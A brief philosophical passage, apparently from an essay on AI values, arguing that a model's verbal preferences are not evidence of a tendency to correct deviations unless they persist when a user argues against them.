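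This is a plausible account of how a model could have an implicit norm, but a preference for certain words isn't the same as a tendency to correct deviations from it. One model might condemn killing in ordinary conversation but go along with a user who built up a long argument in its favour. Another might keep returning to its original answer. Only the second model's behaviour would be evidence of a tendency to correct, and even that would leave open whether the norm meets the further conditions for being a value. Conversations in which nobody challenges the answer can't distinguish the two models.
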